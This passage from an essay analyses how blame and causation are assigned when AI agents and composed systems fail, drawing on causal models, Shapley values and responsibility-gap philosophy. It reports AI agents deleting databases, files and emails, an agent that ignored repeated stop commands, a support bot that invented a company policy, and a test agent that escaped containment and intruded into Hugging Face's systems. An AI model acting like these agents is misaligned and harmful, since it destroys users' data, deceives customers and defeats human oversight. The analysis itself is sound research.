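| Authorised | Met in part: engineers let Kiro make changes, but no second person approved them | Unclear: Kiro asks for authorisation by default, but Amazon did not say whether it asked here |
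| Serves the purpose | Unclear: Kiro reportedly chose deletion as the best course | Not addressed |
| Safe | Not met: customers lost a system for 13 hours | Not met, but the effect was extremely limited |
| Held responsible | Engineers who let the tool work without intervening | The user, because of the access controls, and not the AI |

Amazon's defence is mainly about permission. It argued that a misconfigured role could have caused the same problem with any tool, or with no tool at all, and that the involvement of AI was a coincidence. The first claim is plausible, since a person with excessive access can also delete the wrong thing. But a role only makes an action possible, and someone or something still has to choose it. If the newspaper's account is correct, Kiro chose to delete the environment. Whether its involvement was a coincidence depends on whether an engineer with the same access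 would have done the same, and neither side has published evidence on this.

"User error" also leaves open which user made the error. Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* quotes Amazon's explanation that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected". If the engineer did not know about the extra permissions, whoever configured the role may have made the mistake. Amazon's statement does not mention managers, although Engadget reports that the company's leaders wanted 80% of developers to use Kiro each week and tracked how many did. Such a target affects how often engineers hand this kind of work to an agent, even though it does not authorise any particular deletion.

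After the outage, Amazon made peer review mandatory for access to production systems. The Decoder finds this hard to reconcile with the claim of simple user error. The change suggests that Amazon saw a weakness in the process as well as in one engineer's settings. It does not show that Kiro was at fault, because a second reviewer can catch a person's mistake as well as a tool's. Amazon came closer to acknowledging a weakness in the process in March 2026, after a separate series of outages on its shopping website and app. According to Nolan, it said that only one of those incidents involved AI, and that its systems had allowed a user error to have a broader impact than it should have. CNBC reported that an internal document originally listed AI-assisted changes as a factor in a trend of incidents, and that the reference was removed before a meeting.

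Wang and colleagues describe the Kiro incident without mentioning Amazon's denial. In their version, the tool inherited an engineer's elevated access and so bypassed the requirement for two people to approve a change. They conclude that the tool took over the engineer's place in the approval process as well as the engineer's permissions. The worry is reasonable even if the details are wrong. An organisation that trusts an experienced engineer to act alone is relying on that engineer's judgement, which a tool does not inherit along with the access.

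Nobody outside Amazon can show that the Kiro outage was a pure composition failure either. The newspaper relied on anonymous sources, and Amazon has a commercial reason to blame the access controls because it sells Kiro to customers. Both sides agree that the permissions were too broad to be safe, but they disagree about what Kiro did with them.

### What users could know, see, stop and undo

Wang and colleagues looked for patterns in 695 incidents involving AI agents, drawn from two public databases of reported AI failures. They defined agents broadly, to include chatbots and voice assistants. In 453 incidents, autonomy was low, meaning a person took part in each step. In the other 242, autonomy was high, meaning the agent led the work while people delegated it, approved proposals or watched. The researchers sorted the failures into 12 kinds, and an incident could belong to more than one.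 All 12 occurred at both levels of autonomy but took different forms at each.

Some users did not know what they were dealing with or what authority it had. Cursor's customer-support agent signed its replies "Sam" and explained a login fault by citing a company policy that did not exist. Customers took this for an official statement, and some reportedly cancelled their subscriptions. Another user asked Anthropic's Claude Cowork to tidy a desktop and could not see which files it was removing until a folder with about 15 years of family photographs was gone.

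People could not always stop a failure they could see. In 60 incidents, the failure became visible too late for anyone to intervene, and 54 of these involved high autonomy. The researchers include PocketOS among them because nobody could have reacted within nine seconds. In another 42 incidents, people tried and failed to stop the system or hand control to a human. A director at Meta watched an agent called OpenClaw delete emails and repeatedly told it from a phone to stop. It continued, and had deleted more than 200 messages by the time the director reached a computer and shut it down.

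Users also lacked an effective way to repair the harm in 42 incidents. While clearing temporary files for one project, Google's Antigravity agent deleted everything on a section of the user's disk with a command that bypassed the recycle bin. An agent testing a booking system removed a stranger from a waiting list and could not restore the person's place. Whether an action can be undone depends on who is trying, as when Railway could restore PocketOS's database but PocketOS could not.

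These counts do not show how common such failures are. The databases contain what people noticed and reported, so they probably over-represent severe and newsworthy cases. The researchers also acknowledge that the comparison between low and high autonomy is partly a comparison between older and newer systems. They did not test the same model on the same task with different settings, but they recommend that others do.

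Wang and colleagues' main conclusion is that what people could know, see, stop and undo depended on how someone had set up the agent, and not only on the model. If Operator had been configured to report prices but not to buy anything, it would have produced a list of eggs. The examples support this well enough, since no model can buy anything without access to a means of payment. Wang and colleagues infer that whoever configured the deployment is partly responsible. That is simple to apply if one person did it, as Grigorev did. At PocketOS, three companies did the configuring: Cursor supplied the agent and its built-in instructions, PocketOS wrote the project rules and stored the token, and Railway decided what the token could do.

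## Cause: how much each part contributed

After the loss in the two-copy example, the vendor could correctly say that the data would have survived without the operator's command, and the operator could correctly say the same about the planner's plan. Lawyers, philosophers and computer scientists have developed exact tests for causes, and some of these tests score each contributor's responsibility. The scores for this loss range from full responsibility to none, depending on the test.

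### The but-for test

Tort law, the law of compensation for wrongs, most often uses the but-for test, under which an act caused a harm if the harm would not have happened without it. In the two-copy example, the three main candidates are the planner's plan, the operator's command and the missing lock. All three pass the test, because the data would have survived without the plan, without the command or with a lock.

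The but-for test fails when more than one cause is enough on its own to produce the harm. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (Halpern, 2014) gives the example of a forest where lightning strikes and an arsonist drops a match, and either alone would have burned the forest down. Removing just one of them would not have prevented the fire, so by the but-for test neither caused it. Lawyers call such harms overdetermined. Engineered systems are prone to them because designers often duplicate parts. If the firm had run two planners and both had erased copy B, neither plan would have been a but-for cause of the loss.

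### Structural causal models

The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl developed a definition of cause that covers such cases. It relies on a structural causal model, a list of variables and a set of equations that describe how they affect each other. The forest example needs three variables, lightning, match and fire, each equal to 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. If either source is enough, the equation is fire = max(lightning, match). If the wood is so wet that the fire needs both, it is fire = min(lightning, match). The equations work in one direction only, so removing the match can prevent the fire, but putting out the fire does not change the value of match. To find out what would have happened otherwise, the modeller sets a variable to a new value and recalculates the rest.

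Under the Halpern–Pearl definition, a factor caused an outcome if it meets three conditions:

1. The factor and the outcome both occurred.
2. There is some setting of the other variables under which the outcome depends on the factor. The factor must also still produce the outcome under that setting, even if the steps between them keep the values they actually had.
3. The factor includes nothing superfluous. Dropping a match while sneezing is not a cause, because dropping the match is enough.

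In the forest example, the fire depends on the match if the modeller sets the lightning to 0, so the match is a cause. The lightning is a cause by the same reasoning. The second half of condition 2 excludes factors that never took effect. If the lightning had burned the forest down before the match landed, the match would not be a cause, provided the model has a variable for whether the match set anything alight.

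Beckers (2021), in *Causal Sufficiency and Actual Causation*, considers this by far the most influential approach, but reports that dozens of papers have tried to improve on it. Halpern and Pearl have also revised it. The choice of version does not matter for the two-copy example, because *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (2015) shows that a but-for cause is a cause under all three main versions. In the example, loss = min(plan, command, no lock). Each factor is a but-for cause, because all three had the value 1 and changing any of them to 0 prevents the loss.

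### Degrees of responsibility

This definition only separates causes from non-causes. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, add a degree of responsibility, which is 0 for a factor that is not a cause and 1/(k+1) for one that is. The number k is the fewest other changes needed before changing that factor would change the outcome. If a candidate wins an election 11–0, five other voters must switch sides before one more switch would change the result, so each voter has a degree of 1/6. If the candidate wins 6–5, switching any one winning vote would change the result, so k is 0 and each of those voters has a degree of 1.

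In the two-copy example, the plan, the command and the missing lock are each decisive without any other change, so each has a degree of 1/(0+1) = 1. This means that changing any one of them, with everything else left as it was, would have prevented the loss. The degrees are not shares of a whole, so they can add up to 3.

*Causal Analysis of Failures of Cyber-Physical Systems with Continuous Inputs* (Yaacov, Kelly and colleagues, 2026) proposes a refinement that considers the size of the necessary changes as well as their number. The operator's command only needed to come after the planner had finished, whereas the lock would have cost $30,000 a year. To use such a measure here, someone would have to decide how to compare a delay with a sum of money.

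Chockler and Halpern also define a person's degree of blame as the degree of responsibility they should have expected, averaged over the situations they thought possible before acting. Suppose ten marksmen shoot a prisoner, and they don't know which one of their rifles holds the only live bullet. The marksman who fires it has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but each has a degree of blame of 1/10. In the two-copy example, the operator had no reason to expect the planner to erase B, so the operator's degree of blame is close to 0. The head of operations had an estimate of 2% a year, so the degree of blame for running without a lock that year is 0.02 × 1 = 0.02. This number does not show whether a 2% risk was acceptable. Chockler and Halpern acknowledge that their definitions leave out people's intentions and the alternatives open to them, both of which matter morally.

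### Dividing the loss

Degrees of responsibility cannot divide a bill, because they need not add up to the whole. The Shapley value, a rule from the mathematics of cooperation, always does. Imagine that the contributors arrive one at a time and that each pays for whatever harm its arrival adds. A contributor's share is its average payment over all possible orders of arrival. As a formula, contributor i pays the sum, over every group S that includes i, of

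(s − 1)! (n − s)! / n! × [v(S) − v(S without i)]

where n is the number of contributors, s is the size of the group and v(S) is the harm that would have occurred if only the members of S had contributed.

Ferey and Dehez (2016), in *Overdetermined Causation Cases, Contribution and the Shapley Value*, apply the Shapley value to three firms that poison a salmon pond. One firm releases 50 units of a chemical and the other two release 30 each, and the fish die if the total exceeds 75. The fish would have survived without the first firm's release, but removing just one of the smaller releases would not have saved them. The but-for test would therefore make the first firm pay all the damages, because it measures only what each firm adds to the other two combined. The Shapley value also measures what each firm adds to smaller groups, so the first firm pays two thirds and the others pay a sixth each.

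In the two-copy example, the loss occurs only when the last of the three factors is added. Each factor comes last in two of the six possible orders, so each accounts for a third of the $4 million loss, or about $1.33 million.

| Case | But-for causes | Degree of responsibility | Shapley share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forest fire, either source enough | None | 1/2 each | 1/2 each |
| Forest fire, both sources needed | Both | 1 each | 1/2 each |
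| Election won 11–0 | None | 1/6 each | 1/11 each |
| Poisoned pond | The largest polluter | 1, 1/2 and 1/2 | 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6 |
| Two-copy example | All three | 1 each | 1/3 each |

The two forest fires have the same Shapley shares but different degrees. According to *A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation* (2021), the degree is suitable for comparing cases, while the Shapley value compares contributors within one case. The plan's share is a third because all three factors were necessary and the rule gives equal contributors equal shares. This does not mean that the plan destroyed a third of the data, since the firm would have lost none of it without the plan.

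Shapley shares also depend on who counts as one contributor. Suppose the vendor answers for the plan, and the firm answers for both the operator's command and the missing lock. If these count as three contributions, the firm's shares add up to two thirds and the vendor's share is one third. But if the firm counts as a single contributor, there are only two contributors, both necessary, and each pays half. The vendor then pays about $670,000 more, and the firm that much less, even though the events are the same.

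Some researchers use the Shapley value to divide blame as well as money. Friedenberg and Halpern (2019), in *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings*, imagine 100 fishermen whose lake will lose all its fish if ten or more of them overfish. Each expects at least ten others to overfish, so each can say that holding back would have made no difference. Friedenberg and Halpern therefore start with the blameworthiness of the group, which depends on how much its members could have reduced the risk by coordinating and on what they would have had to give up to do so. They then use the Shapley value to divide that blameworthiness among the members. They leave open whose beliefs to use, and whose estimate of what the members would have given up. *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) cites the further objection that this kind of division may put more blame on whoever contributes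 more to a shared task.

### Why the missing lock counts

The plan and the command were events, but the missing lock was an absence, and there were many others. A third copy, a second person reviewing disk replacements, or a passing employee unplugging the disk that held copy B would have saved the data, so the absence of each passes the but-for test. If a modeller adds the missing third copy as a fourth factor, all four have a degree of 1, but the Shapley share of each original factor falls from a third to a quarter. With enough absences added, the plan's share becomes negligible.

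Halpern discusses this problem with the case of a patient who stays ill because nobody in a hospital with 100 doctors gives him his medicine. Any of the doctors could have given it, but only one was assigned to him. A modeller can leave the other 99 out of the model, or can rank situations by how normal they are and consider only alternatives at least as normal as what happened. Normality includes both what people usually do and what morality, law or convention requires of them. Doctors normally treat the patients assigned to them and not other doctors' patients, so only the assigned doctor's omission is a cause.

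By the same reasoning, the missing lock is a cause only if having a lock would have been at least as normal as not having one. That is easy to defend if a contract or good engineering practice called for a lock. If nobody had any reason to install one, its absence is part of the background, like the oxygen in the forest. Anyone who lists the missing lock as a cause but not the passing employee is therefore assuming that somebody should have installed the lock. That assumption is reasonable here because the firm had considered a lock and decided against it, but nobody could prove it from the logs.

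A ranking by normality could also remove the plan and the command from the list, since both were routine jobs that followed their rules. Halpern compares this to a seat belt that meets the legal standard but breaks under extreme force in a crash. Legally, the cause of death is the circumstances of the crash, not the belt. If running without a lock was also normal, none of the three factors counts as a cause of the data loss. Halpern concedes that the modeller has a lot of freedom, because a suitable ranking can make any causal claim false.

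### Comparing parts with their specifications

Another approach is to judge each part against its own specification from the start. Aryan, Chockler and Mousavi (2026), in *Causal Liability in Autonomous Systems*, do this for products such as self-driving cars. They want manufacturers to write the method into contracts with suppliers, so that a manufacturer that has to pay for an accident can recover some of the cost. They use four definitions:

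- A component takes inputs and turns them into one output, which may differ from the output in its specification.
- The failure set contains every state of the system that counts as a failure.
- A fix replaces a component as built with a version that matches its specification.
- A cause is a set of components whose joint fix would have kept the system out of the failure set. No smaller part of that set would have been enough.

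To find a component's liability, the method takes each causal set that contains it and fixes all the other members. It measures how far inside the failure set the system remains, which shows how much difference fixing that last component makes. It averages these distances over the causal sets and scales the results so that the components' liabilities add up to 1. To save computing time, it ignores sets larger than a chosen size, such as three.

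In their example of an emergency braking system, a controller calculates the braking force by multiplying the speedometer's reading by a radar reading, which rises as an obstacle gets closer, and then adding 10. Both readings should be 10, giving a force of 110. But each sensor reads 10 too high, and the controller adds an extra 10 by mistake. A force of 250 or more counts as a failure because the brakes cannot handle it.

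| Component fixed | Braking force | Failure? |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20 × 20 + 10 + 10 = 420 | Yes |
| Speedometer | 10 × 20 + 10 + 10 = 220 | No |
| Radar | 20 × 10 + 10 + 10 = 220 | No |
| Controller | 20 × 20 + 10 = 410 | Yes |

The speedometer and the radar are both causes of the failure, and each bears half the liability. The controller is faulty but bears none, because fixing it would not have prevented the failure. In a second version, every component has a tolerance, and only fixing both sensors prevents the failure. The speedometer is further outside its tolerance, so it bears about 80% of the liability and the radar about 20%.

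Aryan and colleagues compared their method with the Shapley value on randomly generated systems of 5 to 14 components, using 1,000 systems for each combination of system size and limit on causal set size. They added up the differences between the shares the two methods assigned, which gives 0 for complete agreement and 2 for complete disagreement. The total was 0 for at least three quarters of the systems in every setting. With causal sets of up to three components, the total exceeded 0.4 in at most 4.1% of systems with up to nine components and at most 7.3% of larger systems. With causal sets of up to two, it exceeded 0.4 in up to 18.3% of systems. Their method was also much faster on larger systems.

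These results show that, on simple artificial systems, the method is a good substitute for the Shapley value and takes less computation. They do not show that either division is fair. The researchers also tested only failures that would not have happened if every component had met its specification, which excludes composition failures.

### Why valid parts bear no share

A composition failure gives a very different result. Suppose that every component already matches its specification:

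1. Fixing a component replaces it with an identical one.
2. The system therefore behaves exactly as before, and it still fails.
3. No set of fixes prevents the failure, so no set of components is a cause.
4. A component that belongs to no causal set has no liability, so every component's liability is zero.

Aryan and colleagues prove that a component that matches its specification never belongs to a cause, and that a component that belongs to no cause bears no liability. When every component matches its specification, all the liabilities are therefore zero and cannot be scaled to add up to 1.

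In the two-copy example, the planner and the maintenance tool already followed their rules, so fixing them would not have saved the data. The plan and the command each had a degree of responsibility of 1, but the planner and the tool each have a liability of 0. The two measures differ because the degree of responsibility depends on what would have happened if the planner had not acted, whereas liability depends on what would have happened if it had acted as specified. Other methods allow valid parts to be causes. In *Program Actions as Actual Causes* (2015), for example, a cause can include the actions of programs that were not faulty.

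A result of zero makes sense for the contracts that Aryan and colleagues have in mind. It means the manufacturer cannot pass the cost on to suppliers who delivered what it ordered, so the manufacturer bears the loss. It does not mean that nobody caused the accident or that nobody should pay. The researchers leave flaws in the manufacturer's own design to future work.

### Adding a specification for the whole system

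A specification for the whole system, such as a rule that the firm must always have at least one healthy copy of its data, can establish that the system failed but not which component should have behaved differently. People who raise the incomplete-specification objection recommend writing such a specification as a remedy. But the failure set already contains this rule, since the lack of a healthy copy makes the outcome a failure.

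Dimitrova (2019), in *Causality Analysis for Concurrent Reactive Systems (Extended Abstract)*, avoids the difficulty by assuming that the specification for the whole system allows everything the components can do together while each keeps to its own specification. Under this assumption, the system can fail only if at least one component breaks its rules. The two-copy example violates the assumption, because both tools kept to their rules and left the firm without a copy. Engineers would have discovered the danger if they had checked the assumption before connecting the tools.

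A component can bear a share only if somebody turns the rule for the whole system into a duty for that component. The duties below are different ways to do this. Each would have saved the data, but they lead to different shares under Aryan and colleagues' method.

| Duty in the specifications | Cause of the loss if nobody built it in | Who bears the share |
|---|---|---|
| None, as in the original example | None | Nobody |
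| The planner must make a temporary third copy before erasing B | The planner | The planner's vendor, 100% |
| The planner and the tool must each take a shared lock before starting | The planner and the tool together | The two suppliers, 50% each |
| A separate gatekeeper must hold back the second job | The missing gatekeeper | Whoever had to supply the gatekeeper, 100% |

Before the loss, the parties could have chosen among these duties by cost and convenience. Afterwards, choosing a duty means choosing who pays, and a vendor could fairly object to a duty that was not in its contract. The gatekeeper is the closest match to the missing lock. If the integrator had promised to supply a lock, it would bear the whole share. Otherwise the share would most naturally fall on the firm, which chose to run without one. That conclusion depends on who decided what, which the calculation does not include.

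### Facts and norms

*Audita* (Du and Chen, 2026) describes a system for investigating accidents among AI agents, robots and people. The system calculates each party's degree of responsibility from their recorded messages and separately checks whether the party breached a duty. It counts a party as culpable only if they both breached a duty and contributed to the harm. The planner and the operator would therefore count as involved in the data loss but not culpable. The missing lock would make a person or company culpable only if they had a duty to provide one.

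Du and Chen tested Audita on 74 simulated accidents in which a machine strikes a worker during maintenance because nobody gave a required order to halt. Every command given was valid. Audita correctly identified the missing order every time. A rival method that removes one action at a time always picked the innocent party whose machine had moved. Language models acting as judges named an innocent party in 67% to 100% of runs, unless the list of candidates included the person who should have ordered the halt. The correct answers followed from the researchers' own definitions, so Audita's perfect score is less impressive than it looks. The judges' errors are more informative, since they suggest that an investigator who looks only at what the components did will tend to blame one of them.

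When Du and Chen also kept the causal facts of their cases fixed and changed only the standard of duty, the findings on culpability changed in 69.8% of cases. They conclude that a verdict should always include the standard used to reach it.

Once the parties agree on a causal model, causal analysis can still establish whether the loss would have happened without the plan, which changes would have prevented it, and whether a supplier's fault made any difference. To agree on a model, they may need evidence that the records lack. For example, Audita can trace only influence that passes through recorded messages, but the planner and the maintenance tool sent each other no messages and interacted only through the disks.

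The analysis provides no way to decide which absences belong in the model, whether to compare a component with its specification or with doing nothing, or which contributors to treat as one party. Dividing the loss can also involve a judgement of fault. The *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of American law, recommends apportioning damages first by causation and then by responsibility. *Multiple Causation, Apportionment, and the Shapley Value* (Ferey and Dehez, 2016) shows that this corresponds to a Shapley value in which some contributors have more weight than others. When every contributor was necessary, the shares are proportional to the weights. If a court gave the plan and the command a weight of 1 each and the missing lock a weight of 8, the lock's share of the $4 million would rise from $1.33 million to $3.2 million. The court would have to justify the 8 by what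 the head of operations knew and ought to have done.

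## Blame: whether anyone is left to deserve it

A court that gave the missing lock more weight than the plan or the command would be judging fault. Some philosophers argue that after a harm like the loss in the two-copy example, no such judgement can be correct, because nobody involved deserves blame. They call this a responsibility gap, where blame for a harm seems called for but nobody meets the conditions for it.

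### The argument for a gap

The argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. A person deserves blame for a harm only if they had control over whether it happened and could have foreseen it.
2. In a composition failure, every person who contributed lacked either the control or the foresight.
3. The machines that contributed are not fit to bear blame.
4. Nothing else that contributed is fit to bear it.
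5. Therefore nobody deserves blame for the harm.

Kiener (2025), who rejects the argument, calls the two requirements in the first premise the control condition and the epistemic condition. In the two-copy example, the operator controlled the command but could not have known that the planner was about to erase copy B. The vendor's engineers decided how the planner behaved, but not what the integrator would connect it to. The head of operations knew that two jobs might overlap, but chose neither job and could not have predicted the day they would overlap. The fourth premise often goes unstated, although it excludes an obvious candidate, the firm itself.

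In *Mind the Gaps* (2019), Burton, Habli and colleagues describe the responsibility gap as the difference between helping to cause an outcome and having enough control over it to be morally accountable. The plan and the command can therefore each have a degree of responsibility of 1 without anybody deserving blame for them. *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025) argues that the usual concept of a responsibility gap is defective and proposes two narrower ones, epistemic responsibility gaps and control misalignments.

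### Many hands and unpredictable machines

A gap might arise because a harm has many contributors or because nobody can predict what a machine will do, and either can happen without the other.

The political theorist Dennis Thompson described the problem of many hands in 1980. Braham and van Hees, in *Voids or Fragmentation*, quote his remark that, because so many officials contribute to government policy, it is "difficult even in principle to identify who is morally responsible". Better records would not solve a difficulty in principle. In *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility*, Braham and van Hees (2009) give the example of herders who share a pasture until their animals have ruined it. No single herder's animals were necessary or sufficient to ruin it, and taking livestock to pasture is not wrong in itself.

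The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied the problem to computing in 1996. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) cite her work in *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, where they warn that responsibility for autonomous AI agents may become too diffuse to have any force. An article on AIhub points out that no single party controls every link in an agent's causal chain, and that agents act faster than people can intervene.

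In 2004, Andreas Matthias made a different argument, about machines that learn. As Leibo and colleagues explain, people usually hold the operator responsible when a machine works as specified, and sometimes the manufacturer when it does not. But if a machine learns its behaviour, the manufacturer may be unable to predict what it will do and the operator unable to control it. Burton and colleagues describe a driving system that gives an object an 83% probability of being a pedestrian in one video frame and 26% in the next, although a person could hardly tell the frames apart.

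In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) asks who would be responsible if an autonomous weapon did something that would normally count as a war crime. The candidates include the people who designed or programmed the weapon, the officer who ordered its use and the machine. Sparrow finds none satisfactory and opposes the use of such weapons for that reason.

The data loss in the two-copy example does not depend on learning or unpredictability. An ordinary scheduling program with the same rule would have erased copy B at the same moment. This matters because Königs (2022), in *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps*, recognizes a gap only if nobody is responsible for what an autonomous system did and the system's autonomy is the reason. Königs excludes the problem of many hands because it also arises without autonomous systems.

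Königs quotes another test, from Johannes Himmelreich, under which there is a gap only if a person who had done what the machine did would have been responsible for it. Königs objects that the answer depends on details of the imagined person that the test leaves open. In the two-copy example, the operator supplies those details. The operator started a job after a check on the other copy had found it healthy, just as the planner did, and deserves no blame. A person in the planner's position would not have deserved any either, so by Himmelreich's test the planner leaves no gap.

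The PocketOS deletion is different. An agent found a powerful token, guessed what it would affect and deleted a customer database. An employee who did that would deserve blame, so it is reasonable to ask whether anyone deserves blame in the agent's place.

### Responsibility voids

Braham and van Hees use game theory to work out when many hands leave nobody responsible. They call the result a responsibility void, an outcome of several people's actions for which none of them is responsible. In their model, someone is responsible for an outcome if three conditions hold:

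1. The person could act intentionally, plan, and tell right from wrong.
2. The person's action was a cause of the outcome, meaning that it was a necessary part of some set of actual conditions that was enough to produce it.
3. The person had a reasonable alternative that was less likely to contribute to the outcome.

The third condition requires only that a person could have chosen a course with a lower risk, even if they did not have full control.

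Braham and van Hees give the example of two friends who arrange to meet but forget to say where. There are two equally likely places, and they go to different ones. Each is responsible for where they went, but neither is responsible for the missed meeting, because the other place was just as likely to be wrong.

A simplified version of the two-copy example works the same way. One technician must rebuild copy A and another copy B on the same day, each in either the morning or the afternoon. They cannot communicate, and the data is lost if they choose the same time. Suppose both choose the morning.

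| Person | Risk from the choice made | Risk from the alternative | Responsible for the loss? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A technician who thinks the other is equally likely to choose either time | 50% (morning) | 50% (afternoon) | No |
| A technician who thinks the other is 80% likely to choose the morning | 80% (morning) | 20% (afternoon) | Yes |
| A manager who could have required a lock and thinks either time equally likely | 50% (no lock) | 0% (lock) | Yes |

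If the game contains only two technicians like the one in the first row, the loss is a void. Each caused it, but neither had a safer option. Adding the manager removes the void, even though the technicians' choices and the loss stay the same. Anyone who claims nobody was responsible therefore has to show they have included everyone who could have made the harm less likely. The manager's row also assumes that a lock was a reasonable alternative. Braham and van Hees simplify their model by treating every available alternative as reasonable, but in practice a lock costs money.

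Voids can also arise from mistaken beliefs. In what Braham and van Hees call an epistemic void, each person assigns zero probability to what actually happens because of a justified but false belief. They once dismissed such voids as too peculiar to worry about, but now accept that this argument is not very convincing outside committees. The operator in the two-copy example had such a belief, because nothing suggested that copy B was about to disappear, but the head of operations did not, because the firm had put the chance of an overlap at 2% a year.

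#### The price of ruling out voids

Braham and van Hees also prove that a decision procedure can exclude both voids and fragmented responsibility only if it has a dictator, a person who can force any possible outcome whatever the others do. They call responsibility fragmented when the people responsible for an outcome are responsible for different features of it. If a committee appoints a male theorist, for example, one member's vote may have made the appointment of a man more likely, and another's the appointment of a theorist.

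The theorem shows that every procedure without a dictator allows either voids or fragmentation in some circumstances, but not how often they occur. Braham and van Hees would rather accept fragmentation, because a void would let culpable managers escape blame after disasters such as the sinking of the *Herald of Free Enterprise*. An organisation that takes their advice should expect different people to answer for different parts of a loss. One might answer for the timing of a job and another for a missing safeguard.

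### What control and foresight require

The second premise is plausible only if blame requires control over the harmful event itself. Himmelreich (2019) denies this for autonomous weapons. The argument for a gap assumes that commanders have no control over whether such weapons inflict harm. Himmelreich rejects that assumption and suggests more generally that superiors can be morally responsible because they are in command. The head of operations could not choose when the two jobs would collide, but could decide whether the system allowed them to collide.

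A similar question is how detailed foresight must be for someone to be to blame. Königs imagines an engineer who designs, programs and operates an autonomous vehicle alone, so that responsibility isn't spread across many people. The engineer sends the vehicle out without trying to anticipate or reduce its risks, and after that cannot control it or predict precisely what it will do. It injures bystanders. The engineer is still to blame, because sending it out without that effort was negligent. It was enough to foresee that such a vehicle might hit somebody.

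An incident in July 2026 shows the same difference between a kind of harm and its details. According to DeBardeleben's *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* (2026), OpenAI was testing an agent's hacking ability when the agent escaped its test environment through a previously unknown vulnerability. While looking for solutions to the test, it broke into the live systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face later reconstructed about 17,600 actions over several days.

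No person directed each step, but OpenAI had instructed the system to pursue advanced exploitation, made it less likely to refuse such tasks, and relied on containment that failed. DeBardeleben argues that saying the model "went rogue" misplaces accountability, because it was still pursuing the objective it was given. OpenAI could not have named the vulnerability in advance, but its use of containment shows it foresaw that the agent might attack something outside the test. Whether OpenAI deserves blame depends on how good the containment should have been.

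Königs argues that such cases pose a dilemma for people who believe in responsibility gaps. They could say that a system's autonomy excuses even careless or malicious people, which is very hard to accept. Or they could say that it excuses only people who took due care, but then they have to describe a situation where careful people would have deserved blame if the machine had been conventional. Königs does not rule out such situations but thinks nobody has specified one.

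*The risks of autonomous machines* goes further and denies that responsibility gaps exist. It argues that either no one is to blame for the harm, or the blame is indirect and belongs to designers, engineers, manufacturers or regulators. Daniel Tigard, in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, also rejects the idea that technology creates such a gap. Tigard therefore disagrees with both the pessimists who want a moratorium on AI systems and the optimists who accept the gap but hope to bridge it. Kiener argues that many people are responsible for harms caused by AI.

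Someone who believes in responsibility gaps could answer that composition failures are the missing case. Everyone takes due care over their own part, nobody looks after the whole, and the harm is serious enough that people feel somebody must be to blame. But if the parts were going to share data, roads or patients, somebody decided to put them together, and that person may have been careless about how they would work together. If that person also took due care, the harm was an accident and nobody deserves blame for it, even if the victims still want someone to blame.

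This reply is weaker on how much blame someone deserves. If the risk is 2% a year, a firm that runs without a lock for ten years has about an 82% chance of losing nothing (0.98¹⁰ ≈ 0.82). Two heads of operations could make the same decision on the same evidence, and only one might lose the data. If blame depends on the quality of the decision, both deserve the same modest amount, which may seem too little to the people who lost their data. *Responsibility Gaps* (Da Silva 2024) discusses such cases, including the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill. Individuals were responsible for the crash, but on leading theories their joint responsibility does not cover all the harm. People who find this unsatisfactory have a reason to look for someone or something else to blame.

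### Leaving the whole to somebody else

If blame often belongs to whoever should have considered the combination, it matters whether engineers see considering it as their job. David Gray Widder and Dawn Nafus, in *Dislocated Accountabilities in the "AI Supply Chain"* (2023), interviewed 27 AI engineers in industry, universities and open-source projects. Engineers build AI systems largely from existing software modules, which many people work on before they become a product. The interviewees often did not see the questions in responsible-AI guidelines as within their power, abilities or responsibility. They tended to leave such work to whoever came before or after them in the supply chain.

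Interviews with 27 people cannot show how common this attitude is among engineers, or that it has caused any particular accident. But they suggest how a system can end up with nobody looking after the whole, even if nobody decided on that. The maker of a module may assume the integrator will test the combination, while the integrator assumes the maker has tested the module for such uses.

A person who makes that assumption has a good excuse if the other party has agreed to do the work. Without such an agreement, the assumption is a guess, and the person can be at fault for not asking. Managers who divide up the work without assigning anyone to check the result can also be at fault, because they control whether that gap remains, even though they may never touch the code.

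A 2026 framework in the journal *Digital Society* describes a similar loss in automated work as a "responsibility cascade". According to SmarterArticles' *The Moral Crumple Zone* (2026), an essay about workers who absorb the blame for AI systems, the framework holds that moral responsibility is gradually lost over the steps of an agent's workflow. For example, one model may draft a plan and another retrieve the data for it before a tool acts. The term describes people's sense of responsibility more accurately than their actual responsibility. Adding a step can make everyone feel less responsible, but it does not excuse a person who knew of a danger at the start and could have removed it.

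### Blaming the organisation

The fourth premise fails if an organisation can deserve blame as an agent in its own right. The philosopher Philip Pettit supports this view with a puzzle about committees. Suppose three managers have to decide whether to connect the planner and the maintenance tool to the same data. They vote on three questions and approve the connection if a majority answers yes to each.

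| | Is the planner safe? | Is the tool safe? | Is the connection safe? | Would this person approve? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manager 1 | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Manager 2 | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Manager 3 | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Committee | Yes, 2–1 | Yes, 2–1 | Yes, 2–1 | Yes, by its rule |

The committee approves a connection that all three managers oppose. Every vote was honest and correctly counted, so if the connection causes harm, the decision is a kind of composition failure. Pettit concludes that no individual is responsible for such a decision, although the group can be. Pettit also warns that if nobody could blame the group either, its members would have an incentive to organise their work so that they profited from harm without being blamed.

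Braham and van Hees do not accept that the managers escape blame. Any of them could have blocked the connection by answering no to a question where they believed the answer was yes. Braham and van Hees consider such strategic voting a reasonable alternative, so there is no void here under their model. They call the void in Pettit's case normative because it arises only if morality forbids such voting. In a safety review, false answers would mislead others, so a better option was for a manager to point out that everyone opposed the connection and ask for a vote on the connection itself.

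In *Group Agency* (2011), Christian List and Pettit argue that a group is fit to bear responsibility if it faces a morally significant choice, can judge the options, and can control which one it takes. The firm in the two-copy example meets these conditions. It had to choose whether to protect its customers' data, it had estimates of the risk and the cost, and it could have bought the lock. Its procedures also outlast the people who follow them, so if the head of operations left, the firm could still admit the mistake and change how it approves such systems.

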